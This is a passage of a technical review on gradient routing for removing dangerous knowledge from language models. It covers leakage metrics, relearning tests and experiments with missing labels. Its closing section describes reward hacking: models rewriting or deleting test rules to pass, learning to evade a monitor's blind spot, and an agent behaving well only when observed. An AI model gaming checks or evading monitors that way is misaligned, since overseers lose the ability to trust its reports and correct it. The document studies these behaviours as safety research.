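A better experiment would measure what the kept weights can do after deletion, and change one part of the training at a time. It would first train the component on labeled forget data only, then continue training on unlabeled data under four conditions. The last column of the table shows the value a would reach in the toy model with two weights per neuron, if b had reached 0.8 in the first stage and a started the second at 0.01.

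| Component during training on unlabeled data | What could protect the kept weights | Final a |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing | 1.00 |
| On but frozen | Smaller updates | 0.20 |
| On but frozen, with a new, untrained component learning beside it | Smaller updates, and an even split of what remains | 0.10 |
| On and still learning | Smaller updates, and a smaller share for the kept weights | 0.01 |

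The developer deletes all removable parts before testing. The last two conditions start with almost the same error, and both let the model store new learning outside the kept weights. If the kept weights learn less in the last condition, it is probably because the component already has the right features. If they learn the same amount in both, inoculation and spare capacity would be enough to explain the protection. The experiment should also control for Adam, for example by using Ward and colleagues' correction in every condition.

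Ward and colleagues ran something close to the second and fourth conditions. When they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on coding transcripts, their method did better than a removable adapter trained on labeled cheating and then frozen. They conclude that inoculation by a fixed adapter is probably not the whole explanation. However, they did only one training run per method and did not include the third condition. With a frozen adapter, only the kept weights can learn to reduce the remaining error, so an adapter that keeps learning could do better even if its existing features gave it no advantage.

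## How leakage into the kept weights is measured

To find out whether a component absorbed anything, researchers have to remove it and measure how much unwanted knowledge remains in the kept weights. The simplest way is to compute the model's loss on forget data after this ablation. A higher loss means the model predicts the data less well, but the loss can rise even when most of the unwanted knowledge remains.

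### Why a high loss can mislead

Deleting part of a network may make it worse at everything. When Cloud and colleagues deleted the virology neurons from their 700-million-parameter model, the loss rose more on ordinary web pages than on biology papers. With a test on biology papers alone, this general damage would have looked like the removal of virology knowledge.

A handful of tokens can also account for most of a rise in average loss, which can make a narrow failure look like a broad loss of ability. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.5 on each of 100 tokens. If deletion leaves the loss on 95 of them unchanged and raises it to 15 on the other five, the average rises to almost 2.2. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the size Shilov and colleagues used, gives a loss of only 10.8, so the model does far worse on those five tokens than if it knew nothing.

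### Logit calibration

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Deletion can lower the scores of a whole group of tokens at once. Suppose a model gives the correct next word of a Spanish story a probability of 80%, all other Spanish words together 15%, and English words 5%. If deletion lowers the score of every Spanish word by 10, the correct word's probability drops to 0.07% and its loss rises from 0.22 to 7.2. The correct word still outscores every other Spanish word by the same margin as before, and adding 10 back to every Spanish word's score would restore the model's original predictions.

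Shilov and colleagues correct for such shifts with logit calibration. After training, and after deletion if the model has a removable component, they add one trainable number to each token's score, 50,257 numbers in all. They choose these numbers to minimize

ℓ_forget + 100 · ℓ_retain

where the two terms are the losses on forget and retain data. The factor of 100 keeps calibration from improving the model's Spanish at the expense of its English. Each number is the same in every sentence, so calibration can correct how likely a word is overall, but it can't teach the model which word fits a particular sentence.

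Filtered models are calibrated in the same way, using forget data they never trained on. They need this because each training step raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of the others, so the score of a Spanish word that never appears in training only goes down. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) describes the same process in models that lose old abilities during further training. In five settings, 31% to 51% of that forgetting came from the output weights of rare tokens. Editing the affected weights afterwards reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, so calibration after training may not fully undo this drift either.

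### Which tokens got worse

Even after calibration, an average loss can hide uneven changes across tokens, so Shilov and colleagues also plotted the calibrated loss of individual tokens in their biology test articles. The SGTM model had more tokens with moderately high losses than the filtered models did, but no long tail of extreme losses, which means that a few extreme tokens don't explain its high average.

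Roland and colleagues looked at individual sentences about virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. With the matching GRAM module off, the largest increases were on specialist words such as "latency", "fission" and "scission", and the loss on ordinary function words hardly changed. This is what one would hope to see from targeted removal. But the unlearning method MaxEnt produced the same pattern, and fine-tuning mostly reversed what MaxEnt had done. Losses can rise on exactly the right words while the knowledge is still there. (Roland and colleagues also picked the sentences to illustrate the effect, so they are not a random sample.)

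### Comparing models at equal retain loss

General damage is easier to rule out when comparing models that are equally good at everything else. Shilov and colleagues saved each model at regular intervals during training and plotted its forget loss against its retain loss. A reader can then find the point where a filtered model had the same retain loss as a finished SGTM model and compare their forget losses. SGTM did better than imperfect filters in this comparison.

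An unfinished model and a damaged one can have the same average loss but different weaknesses. The choice of retain data also matters, because removing biology could hurt chemistry much more than film history. Shilov and colleagues therefore made the comparison twice in the Wikipedia experiment, once with general articles and once with articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

### Leakage in equivalent tokens

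None of these checks produces a leakage rate. Shilov and colleagues define one by comparing the SGTM model with standard models, which have no removable component and train normally on everything they are given. They train a series of standard models on all the retain data plus increasing amounts of forget data, and find the amount that gives the same forget loss as the SGTM model. Then

leakage = N_standard / N_unlabeled

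where N_standard is that amount of forget data and N_unlabeled is the amount of unlabeled forget data the SGTM model trained on. The match usually falls between two of the standard models, so they draw a straight line between the two losses and read off the amount.

In their example, the model trained on English and Spanish stories, and 20% of the Spanish text had no label. That was 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model's loss on Spanish matched that of a standard model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so

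leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067

Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model is a standard model trained on all the unlabeled forget data.

The result is easier to judge as a filter's discovery rate. With a discovery rate of d, a removable component does as well as a filter with a discovery rate of

1 − (1 − d) × leakage

In the example this comes to 99.87%. A filter would have to catch all but about one in 740 Spanish tokens to leave the model with as little Spanish as SGTM did with 80% labeled.

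The model in the example had 64 million parameters. Its leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as the unlabeled share of the Spanish text rose to 40%. Shilov and colleagues also trained models with 8, 18 and 34 million parameters, and leakage fell as size increased at every unlabeled share they tried.

#### What the size trend leaves open

Shilov and colleagues also trained the larger models on more data, as is standard, so the smallest trained for 3,989 steps and the largest for 33,120. Longer training could lower leakage by itself, because a component can't absorb much until it has learned from labeled examples, and that early period is a smaller part of a long run. The removable component stayed at 64 neurons per layer, which was 12.5% of the neurons in the smallest model and 3.1% in the largest. If this had any effect, it probably made absorption harder in the large models, which makes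 the trend a little more impressive.

Total leakage can rise even when the leakage rate falls. The largest model trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest, so at the same discovery rate it saw about eight times as many unlabeled Spanish tokens. Its leakage rate would have to be less than about an eighth of the smallest model's for the equivalent number of tokens to fall. The total matters more than the rate if a roughly constant number of bad examples is enough to teach a model something, as Souly and colleagues found for trigger phrases.

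#### How far to trust the number

The measure converts a loss into a number of tokens, so anything else that raises the SGTM model's loss also lowers its measured leakage. Suppose that each tenfold increase in Spanish text lowers a standard model's loss by 1. General damage that adds 0.3 to the SGTM model's loss would then cut its measured leakage in half. The standard models train on the same English text as the SGTM model, but the SGTM model usually ends up slightly worse at English.

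Shilov and colleagues also measured leakage without logit calibration, to keep the comparison across sizes simple. If deletion pushed the scores of Spanish words too low, leakage would look smaller than it was. Standard models trained on very little Spanish partly share this problem, so the size of the error is hard to estimate.

The experiment could also overstate leakage, because labeled Spanish stories could update the token embeddings, which stay in the model after deletion. Anything the embeddings learned from those stories counts toward the numerator, but the denominator includes only unlabeled text.

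The test's main limitation is its data. Spanish uses many words that never appear in English, so the two are easy to separate, while dangerous virology overlaps much more with ordinary medicine. The Spanish stories were also translations of English stories in the same training set, so the test measured whether the model learned a language and could not show whether it learned facts found only in forget data. The unlabeled stories were a random sample of all the Spanish stories, so the leakage of 0.0067 does not indicate how much would leak if a classifier missed every harmful forum post.

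### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues' compute ratio, which appeared earlier in the comparison of GRAM with other designs, also translates a loss into something easier to interpret. It compares a model with a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data. They test the baseline about 100 times during training and fit a curve to its loss on each subject:

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

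Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants chosen to fit the curve. Turning the formula around gives the number of steps at which the baseline reached a given loss ℓ:

L⁻¹(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio is this number for the tested model, divided by the same number for the finished baseline:

compute ratio = L⁻¹(ℓ_model) / L⁻¹(ℓ_baseline)

For example, let A be 10, α be 0.1 and s₀ be zero, and let the baseline train for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is 3.98. A model with a loss of 4.27 matches the baseline at 5,000 steps, so its compute ratio is 0.5. A model with a loss of 5.01 matches the baseline at 1,000 steps, so its ratio is 0.1. The loss of 4.27 is only 7% higher than the baseline's final loss, so a large difference in training can look trivial when raw losses are compared.

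The ratio can exceed 1 if a model beats the baseline. A model with zero leakage can also score above 0, as the filtered children's-story models did when they scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen. Finding the ratio that corresponds to zero leakage therefore requires a perfectly filtered model.

The two measures also use different reference models. Shilov and colleagues' standard models all train on the full retain data and differ only in the amount of forget data. An early version of Roland and colleagues' baseline has trained on less data of every kind, so a low ratio on virology can reflect weak English as well as missing virology knowledge. The ratio on general text is therefore needed to interpret the ratio on the removed subject.

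Roland and colleagues lower the learning rate over the last 10% of training, which usually brings a quick drop in loss. The baseline hasn't had that drop at its halfway point, so it performs worse than a model whose training was planned to end there. A ratio of 0.5 therefore overstates the compute that such a shorter run would need to do equally well. Shilov and colleagues avoid this problem in their version of the calculation by fitting a curve to the final losses of four fully trained models of different sizes.

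Larger models have lower ratios, but Roland and colleagues point out in their summary of the work that these models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Their ratios are lower because the baseline improved even more. The risk of misuse depends on the absolute level.

All of these numbers depend on losses, which are an imperfect guide to what a person could do with a model. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP.

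### Certificate decoders

A network can also hold information that doesn't affect its output. Cloud and colleagues tested for this in their digit experiment, which routed the digits 0–4 to the first half of a code and 5–9 to the second half. Besides the main decoder, they trained two others, called certificates, each using only one half of the code. They trained the certificates on all ten digits without letting this training change the code. If the main decoder can reconstruct a 3 but the second half's certificate can't, that is good evidence that the second half has little information about 3s.

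Given digits from 0 to 4, the second half's certificate produced almost the same image every time, so its error of 0.32 is roughly that of a decoder that gets no information about the digit. The table shows its average error per pixel for several ways of training the code. The penalties discourage large values in the code and, in some rows, correlations between its halves.

| Training of the code | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
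|---|---|---|
| Routing for both groups, with penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| No routing, digits 5–9 only, with a penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Routing for 5–9 only, with a stronger penalty on the second half | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| No routing, all digits, with penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing, digits 5–9 only, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Here the digits 0 to 4 stand in for forget data, and the second half of the code is the part to keep. In the third row, 0 to 4 could update both halves, as unlabeled forget data can in SGTM. The code still split, but more weakly than with full routing. However, the penalty on the second half was nearly seven times stronger than in the first row, so the penalty may account for much of the split. Cloud and colleagues also tried two versions of routing without any penalties, and neither split the code.

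The main difficulty with certificates is that a perfectly filtered model would fail this test, as the last row shows for the network that never saw the digits 0 to 4. In the same way, general biology might be enough for a new decoder to learn a lot of virology. A certificate shows leakage only if it does better on the kept weights than on a filtered model.

For language models, all three groups relied mainly on losses and on fine-tuning.

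### Relearning tests

Relearning tests go further by letting the weights change. In the Wikipedia test, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles, with about 260,000 biology tokens per step. The model treated with RMU recovered within 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens, while the SGTM model took 350 steps. The weakly filtered model, trained without biology articles, took 325 steps. The strictly filtered model, trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science articles, took 350.

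The early steps of such a run are more informative than the later ones. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. After 350 steps, the SGTM model had seen 92 million biology tokens, two-thirds as many, so by then it was largely learning the subject again. RMU's quick recovery is evidence of hidden knowledge. The 25-step difference between SGTM and the weak filter is much weaker evidence for any conclusion.

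A model that starts with a high loss also takes longer to complete the test, even if it relearns quickly. SGTM ended training slightly worse at general knowledge than the filtered models, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the comparison using earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, whose general loss was about the same as SGTM's. They took the weakly filtered model after 8,500 of its 9,689 steps and the strictly filtered one after 8,000. SGTM took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered checkpoint, and its biology loss stayed above the strictly filtered checkpoint's for roughly the first 100 steps. SGTM's weaker general knowledge is therefore not the main reason it resists relearning.

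At first, though, SGTM's biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, before the two curves converged. Shilov and colleagues take this to mean that SGTM had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially. The effect is small, but these tests are meant to detect such effects, and the number of steps to full recovery would not have shown it.

Other researchers fix the amount of data and measure how far the model recovers. Roland and colleagues used 512 sequences from each removed subject, about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of what the 800-million-parameter baseline had trained on. They allowed up to 200 passes through this sample and recorded the best loss. A sample this small can't teach much virology, so a large recovery points to knowledge that was already there. But the filtered children's-story models went from 0.78 to 0.87 after a similar test, so only a larger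 recovery would suggest leakage.

The fixed budget is also a weaker test for larger models, because Roland and colleagues used the same 512 sequences at every size while the training data grew with the model. This could explain part of the increase in resistance they found in larger models. They describe the budget as representing a limited attacker and expect that even filtered models would partly recover with much more data or compute.

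Neither test gives a leakage rate for unlabeled data. Shilov and colleagues relied on Wikipedia's own topic labels, so nobody knows how much biology was in the articles without a biology label. Roland and colleagues ran their test with complete labels.

### Strengths and blind spots

The table also includes the gradient sizes from the previous section and counts of how often a model misbehaves when a prompt invites it to. These counts are useful for behavior such as cheating.

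| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forget loss after ablation | Worse prediction of forget data | Whether the cause is removal, general damage or a few tokens |
| Logit calibration | Ability hidden by low scores for whole groups of words | Ability hidden in ways that depend on the sentence |
| Per-token losses | A high average that comes from a few extreme tokens | Knowledge that fine-tuning can restore |
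| Comparison at equal retain loss | General damage | Damage to abilities outside the retain test data |
| Leakage | How much unlabeled forget data would teach an ordinary model as much | Rare facts, and examples unlike the labeled ones unless the experiment includes them |
| Compute ratio | How far a model is behind an ordinary one, across subjects and sizes | How much the model knows in absolute terms |
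| Certificate decoder | Information that remains in a network's internal values | Whether the network got it from forget data |
| Relearning test | Suppressed knowledge that returns quickly | Knowledge that only a different or stronger attack would restore |
| Gradient sizes | Which weights a new example would change most | What those weights have already learned |
| Prompts that invite misbehavior | Bad behavior that ordinary prompts don't bring out | Behavior that needs some other prompt |

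## Pretraining experiments with missing labels

The most direct test of absorption starts with a fully labeled dataset and hides some of the labels. Researchers then know exactly which forget data the network trained on without a label, which nobody knows for a real corpus. Three groups have done this during pretraining, and each time the routed model was worse at the forget data than a model filtered with the same labels. Absorption is probably the reason in some of these experiments, but in others general damage or an unusual training setting could explain the result.

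### Forest stories with hidden labels

Cloud and colleagues ran the first such test, with their 28-million-parameter story model. About 80,000 of its 400,000 training stories mentioned trees, forests or woodland. They labeled different shares of these forest stories and treated the rest as retain data. When half are labeled (a discovery rate of 50%), a filter drops 40,000 stories and the model still trains on the other 40,000. ERA trains on all 80,000 and routes only the 40,000 with labels.

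Each method got two scores: how much it raised the loss on forest stories immediately, and how much it did so after fine-tuning on 64 forest stories. The test stories all had correct labels, and every setting had at least five training runs. Whenever some labels were missing, ERA scored higher than data filtering, RMU and DEMix on both.

Cloud and colleagues plot these increases without listing the values. According to the forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, the increases were about 0.5 for ERA and 0.3 for filtering at a discovery rate of 50%, and about 0.25 and 0.15 at 25%. An ordinary model's loss on forest stories was 1.47. An increase of 0.5 in loss raises perplexity by about 65%, and one of 0.3 raises it by about 35%.

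RMU is at a disadvantage in this test because it protects the ability it is supposed to remove. It puts 200 times as much weight on preserving the model's representations of unlabeled stories, including those about forests, as on scrambling its representations of labeled ones.

DEMix did worst, since deleting its forget expert lowered the loss on forest stories. At a discovery rate of 50%, the forget expert trains on 40,000 stories and the retain expert trains on the other 360,000, which include just as many forest stories. After deletion, the model therefore processes forest stories with an expert that had nine times as much training data.

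DEMix's negative score compares two experts inside one model, so it doesn't measure leakage. The retain expert saw the same unlabeled forest stories that a filtered model would see, and probably learned about as much from them.

Absorption may not account for all of ERA's lead over filtering. Some of the lead may come from general damage, because ERA also made the model worse at ordinary stories, and more so as the researchers routed more data. A commenter on the forum post objected that filtering has no such trade-off. ERA's negative multiplier could also contribute. It pushes the original neurons away from labeled forest words, which could cancel some of what they learned from unlabeled stories even if the added neurons absorbed nothing. Repeating the test with a multiplier of zero would separate this effect from absorption, and Shilov and colleagues later ran a similar test with Spanish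 stories.

### Labels on a few words

Cloud and colleagues also tried labels that covered only a small part of a subject. In the 303-million-parameter model, they routed only the word "California", so words like "Oregon" and "Sacramento" were unlabeled. The 300 words that aligned best with the routed number include "Fresno", "Yosemite", "Schwarzenegger" and "almonds". They also include "Kenya", "parsed" and "villain", so the number had picked up some noise or much looser associations.

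Steering the model with this number also worked imperfectly. Of five sampled texts, four were about California or other states, and one was about the nervous system. The researchers never deleted the number, so the experiment doesn't measure leakage.

The researchers did perform a deletion on the 700-million-parameter model, in which they routed 20 virology words. The model had trained on about 13 billion tokens of educational web pages, plus about half of a collection of biology papers. The table shows its loss before the deletion, after the deletion, and after the repair on about four million tokens of web pages and 20 steps of retraining on two biology papers. For biology papers, the last column gives the lowest loss reached during the retraining.

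| Test text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Biology papers, leaving out the 20 routed words | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| Educational web pages | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Only the last column gives evidence of targeted removal. There, the model's perplexity is still about 20% higher on biology papers but only 3% higher on web pages. Leaving out the routed words hardly changes this. The push that complicates the forest test was also negligible here, because the multiplier for the original neurons was −0.00000005.

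However, this is the pretraining result most open to another explanation, because the repair used only web pages. After heavy general damage, a model repaired on web pages should recover better on web pages than on scientific papers, even if the deleted neurons had nothing to do with virology. Retraining on two papers would close only part of that gap. Cloud and colleagues could have checked this explanation by deleting 80 neurons per layer from a model trained without routing, as they did for the story model, or by testing the repaired model on physics papers. They report neither check, and they don't compare the model with a filtered one.

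### Spanish stories

Shilov and colleagues ran a cleaner test with their 64-million-parameter model. SGTM doesn't push the kept weights away from labeled data, and they used logit calibration. They randomly hid a growing share of the Spanish labels and compared SGTM with filtering and with the earlier style of gradient routing.

As more of the Spanish text went unlabeled, SGTM's loss on Spanish fell much more slowly than the filtered model's, and it changed little until more than 20% of the text was unlabeled. At every tested discovery rate below 100%, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering or the earlier style of routing did. On English, it did worse than filtering but better than the earlier routing.

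With 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, SGTM ended with almost the same Spanish loss as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The imperfect filter let through about seven million Spanish tokens, and the model trained on that data was noticeably better at Spanish. SGTM's final English loss was about the same as that model's after 80% of its training. When the two were compared at equal English loss, SGTM still had the higher Spanish loss throughout training.

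Shilov and colleagues' earlier version of routing, which used a multiplier of zero, also lost its effect more slowly than filtering as more labels went missing. Routing can therefore tolerate missing labels without the negative multiplier used in the forest test, though that multiplier may still have added to ERA's lead.

These results fit absorption well. The component could learn Spanish vocabulary and grammar from the labeled stories, and the unlabeled stories used the same vocabulary and grammar. But the component had an unusual amount of Spanish to learn from. Spanish, the forget data, made up about 60% of the training text, with 718 million tokens compared with 466 million in English. Even with 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, more than 400 million labeled tokens remained. A developer who wants to remove a rare subject would have far fewer labeled tokens.

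#### False positives

A real classifier also flags harmless text. In an appendix, Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error across a grid. The share of Spanish found ranged from all to very little, and the share of English wrongly flagged ranged from none to a great deal. If a classifier found 80% of the Spanish and wrongly flagged 20% of the English, a filter would drop about 93 million English tokens and let 144 million Spanish tokens through.

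SGTM and filtering both lose the English stories that were wrongly flagged. Under SGTM, those stories update only the removable component, so deleting it removes what the model learned from them.

SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did whenever the classifier missed some of the Spanish data. The advantage was largest when the classifier found between 40% and 80% of it. But SGTM was worse than filtering at English in most of the grid, though this disadvantage shrank as the classifier got less accurate. Shilov and colleagues suggest drawing a particular classifier's error rates onto the grid, which would let a developer compare the two methods at every threshold the classifier could use.

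The grid tests SGTM under somewhat easier conditions than a real classifier would create. At every point, 10% of the English stories went into the retain pool with correct labels, however bad the simulated classifier was. The false positives were also random English stories. A biology classifier would be more likely to flag articles on medicine, and routing those would move knowledge of a whole neighboring subject into the component.

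### Biology inside other Wikipedia articles

Wikipedia's classification service scores each article on 64 topics. In their Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues labeled each article with only its highest-scoring topic, so some material was unlabeled without their having to hide any labels. For example, an article on antibiotics might be labeled as medicine even though much of it is about bacteria. Any biology in such an article is unlabeled, and it differs from the labeled biology because it appears alongside another subject.

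The weak filter used the same labels as SGTM and dropped the biology articles. The strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. All the models trained for the same number of steps, and the results are averages of three runs.

SGTM ended with a higher loss on biology than either filter. Its biology loss was also higher when the researchers compared the models at equal loss on general articles, or at equal loss on medicine, chemistry and earth science. On those neighboring subjects, its final loss was between those of the two filters. Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM kept some of the medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed, while learning less biology from those articles than the weakly filtered model did.

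Absorption would produce this result, but so could a loss of knowledge about neighboring subjects. The component was on for 90% of the articles outside biology, so it could have learned some ordinary medicine too. Removing it would then make the model worse at predicting text about cells and infections, even if the component had absorbed no biology from unlabeled articles. The comparison at equal loss on neighboring subjects helps rule this out, though it matches a finished SGTM model with filtered models from earlier in training. A more direct test would mark the biology passages inside medical articles and measure the loss on those passages alone.

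Other forms of routing did no better than filtering in this experiment. The earlier style of gradient routing, and a method that switched off the kept weights whenever the model processed a biology article, followed roughly the same trade-off as the weak filter but progressed more slowly. Two looser versions of SGTM, which let biology articles update some of the kept weights, had a worse trade-off than both filters. All of these methods left the removable component on for unlabeled articles, so it could have absorbed biology from them. If it did, the benefit was too small to make up for the methods' other losses, including what the kept weights learned from labeled biology. Preventing the kept weights from learning from labeled biology seems to be as important as leaving the component on.

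Shilov and colleagues repeated the biology experiment with articles on the military and warfare, using history, biography and transportation as the neighboring subjects. SGTM again had the best trade-off.

### GRAM with half of the labels

Roland and colleagues tested models with 400 million parameters using more realistic forget data, which covered virology and the three other subjects from their 800-million-parameter experiment. They removed the labels from half of the training data, including general text. GRAM ran every module on the unlabeled half, while filtering and LoRA branching treated it as general text.

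After training, they deleted all four modules and measured compute ratios. The results are averages of three runs.

| Method, with half of the labels | General text | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA branching | not listed | 0.85 |

GRAM's disadvantage on general text is too small to explain the 0.25 gap on the removed subjects. LoRA branching scored the same as filtering because its main model trains on the same unlabeled papers.

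A score of 0.60 may be close to the lowest any method could reach. When Roland and colleagues trained a 200-million-parameter model with complete labels, LoRA branching, whose main model never saw the labeled papers, scored 0.61 on removed subjects. The minimum is probably somewhat lower at 400 million parameters, because these ratios fall as models grow.

GRAM's training rule makes the result more impressive. Suppose there are 100 virology papers, half of them labeled. The filtered model trains on the 50 unlabeled papers. GRAM's kept weights train on those 50 and on about half of the labeled ones, because the auxiliary spread was 0.5. That makes about 75 papers, not counting that GRAM repeated the labeled papers three or four times. GRAM's kept weights therefore trained on more virology than the filtered model but ended up worse at it. Unlike the filtered model, GRAM had its virology module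 on each time. The kept weights' worse performance is hard to explain unless the module reduced what they learned or changed how they stored it.

The second possibility matters because the kept weights might hold virology knowledge in a form that works only with the module on. Roland and colleagues ran their relearning tests on models with complete labels, so it isn't clear how quickly this model would recover that knowledge. They also didn't use logit calibration, which could lower the apparent amount of knowledge left after deletion.

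They changed GRAM's design to get this result. In their other realistic experiments, each module was about 10% as large as the MLP in an ordinary model. Here they shrank each module to 1.25% and the core to 95%, so the core and all four modules together were the size of one ordinary MLP. They write that these changes were necessary for good performance, but give no results for the original sizes. One plausible reason is that half the training data switched on every module at once. With larger modules, the core could have come to depend on a lot of extra capacity that disappeared when the modules were removed.

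The forum post warns that a component may be too small to hold all the dangerous knowledge, so the network would have to store some of it elsewhere. In GRAM, about 60 neurons per layer were enough for each subject, at least with this amount of data.

Roland and colleagues write in their summary that the relevant module learned far more from unlabeled data than the unrelated ones. The half-labeled test can't confirm this, because they deleted all four modules before measuring anything. Some of the virology knowledge could have ended up in the nuclear physics module. That would matter to a developer who gives a physics laboratory a model with that module on, though not to one who deletes all four.

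### Scaling from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM, LoRA branching and filtering at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. These runs include their largest models, but the data was fully labeled, so they don't test absorption. The amount of general text grew with model size, from about one billion tokens to 99 billion, and text on the restricted subjects always equaled 1% of that amount. In each case, they kept virology and removed the other three subjects.

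GRAM and LoRA branching stayed close to filtering at every size. As models grew, all three fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects, and fine-tuning on a fixed amount of text restored less. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model gains mostly general language skills from any text, so it loses little when a subject is missing. A larger model learns more subject-specific material, which it can't get from general text. That explanation applies to filtering as much as to GRAM, so the trend isn't evidence that larger models have better removable components.

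The results at 2 and 5 billion parameters come from single runs. GRAM's score on virology, the subject it was meant to keep, jumped unexpectedly at 5 billion. At that size, the researchers began keeping the gradients for different modules separate but still repeated the restricted papers as often as before. They believe this made the score higher than intended, and that it would otherwise have been close to filtering's.

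In these runs, "fully labeled" means only that every virology paper from the researchers' biomedical collection had a label. They labeled data by source, so educational web pages about viruses counted as general text, and all three methods could learn from those pages.

The only evidence on how model size affects absorption from unlabeled data comes from Shilov and colleagues, who found that the leakage rate fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. A GRAM run at 5 billion parameters with half of the labels missing would be a far better test.

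### Random gaps and modest models

The experiments with missing labels cover very different amounts of forget data, but most of them removed labels without regard to content.

| Test | Parameters | Forget data as a share of training text | What was unlabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA, forest stories | 28 million | 20% | A random share of forest stories |
| Routing, virology words | 700 million | Not reported | All virology outside 20 words |
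| SGTM, Spanish stories | 64 million | About 60% | A random share of Spanish stories |
| SGTM, Wikipedia biology | 254 million | 3.7%, counting only labeled articles | Biology in articles on other subjects |
| GRAM, four subjects | 400 million | About 1% | Half of all data |

The Spanish test is the best evidence that a component captures unlabeled data through structure shared with labeled data. The shared structure is easy to identify, the result holds across many discovery rates, and the researchers ruled out the simplest ways a high loss could be misleading. GRAM's half-labeled test extends the finding to real scientific subjects that are rare in the training data, but it covers only one discovery rate and uses a design adjusted for the purpose.

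All of these tests measure how well a model predicts text. Anthropic, the AI company that collaborated on GRAM, acknowledges that the method's evaluations didn't include real tasks. A model could become much worse at predicting virology papers and still give useful answers about a specific dangerous procedure. The models were also tiny by current standards. Shilov and colleagues point out that frontier models learn more from each example, so a few missed documents could teach them more. This would make filtering less effective, but it could also let the kept weights learn more harmful material before the removable component takes over.

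Missing labels are also easiest for a component to compensate for when they are missing at random. Roland and colleagues list label errors that depend on the content as an open question. Only the Wikipedia and virology experiments had such errors. The virology experiment had no control for general damage, and in the Wikipedia experiment nobody knew how much of the biology content was unlabeled.

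## Reward hacks that the monitor misses

Reinforcement learning makes any high-scoring attempt more likely, even one that cheats, for instance by tampering with the test that checks the answer. This is called reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an extreme case from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Rates vary widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the safety firm Gray Swan found reward hacking in 0.8% of test scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

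Developers can use a monitor to flag reward hacks during training and reduce the reward for every flagged attempt. The flags serve as labels, so if the monitor misses a whole kind of hack, all examples of that kind are unlabeled.

### Why a blind spot is harder than random gaps

Researchers fixed the discovery rate before training in the pretraining tests, but in reinforcement learning it changes with the model's behavior. At the start, the model that Ward and colleagues trained on arithmetic puzzles hacked on 4.7% of attempts. Their monitor could detect only one kind of hack, rewriting a test to pass trivially, which occurred on 2.0% of attempts, so the discovery rate was about 43%.

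After training with a penalty for flagged attempts, the model stopped using the detectable hack, but on about 26% of attempts it removed a rule from the test, which the monitor never flagged. Because the discovery rate had fallen to zero, a developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer hacked.

A random gap in the labels doesn't have this effect, because a model can't learn to produce the hacks that a monitor misses at random. When the monitor has a blind spot, the removable component can help only if what it learns from one kind of hack carries over to another.

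*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that a 4-billion-parameter model could learn to evade highly accurate monitors by exploiting their systematic flaws. In two other tasks, better monitors reduced hacking from between 70% and 100% to zero, so penalties don't always fail. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which penalties fail, and didn't measure how common such tasks are.

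### An early test on a small grid

Cloud and colleagues had already tried routing on a small version of this problem, using the simulated agent with two experts and a gate. Its five-by-five grid contained a diamond and a ghost, and the researchers wanted the agent to go to the diamond. At an oversight level of 1%, each of those two squares had a 1% chance of being marked. The training program received information about which square the agent had reached only if that square was marked. The agent could see the marks, so it could learn to behave well only when observed.

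An ordinary agent learned to do this. It lost a point for reaching a marked ghost and gained one for reaching any other goal square. After training, it avoided marked ghosts and walked to unmarked ones when they were closer than the diamond.

The routed agent earned the same reward at both squares, so it gained nothing by treating marked and unmarked ghosts differently. The researchers also used known outcomes to train the gate to select the matching expert. After training, they fixed the gate so that only the diamond expert was active. The agent was still useful with 1% oversight, and with 5% it did about as well as the other methods did with 30%.

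The routed agent still walked onto a ghost that lay on the shortest path to the diamond. At 10% oversight, an agent trained on a random tenth of the data, but with every outcome known, eventually did better, though it needed three to four times as much training to reach the routed agent's level.

This blind spot was also easy to cover, because walking to an unmarked ghost takes the same skill as walking to a marked one. The ghost expert could learn everything it needed from the few marked cases. Two ways of cheating on a programming test, however, may have much less in common.

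### How GRAFT works

Ward and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in a method called gradient routing adapter fine-tuning (GRAFT). They freeze a trained model and add two adapters of equal size to every layer. Each adapter is a small group of neurons that runs beside the layer's MLP. In the 8-billion-parameter model, each adapter has 64 neurons per layer, and the two together add about 0.7% to the parameter count. One adapter is the removable component, and the kept weights are the other adapter and the frozen model.

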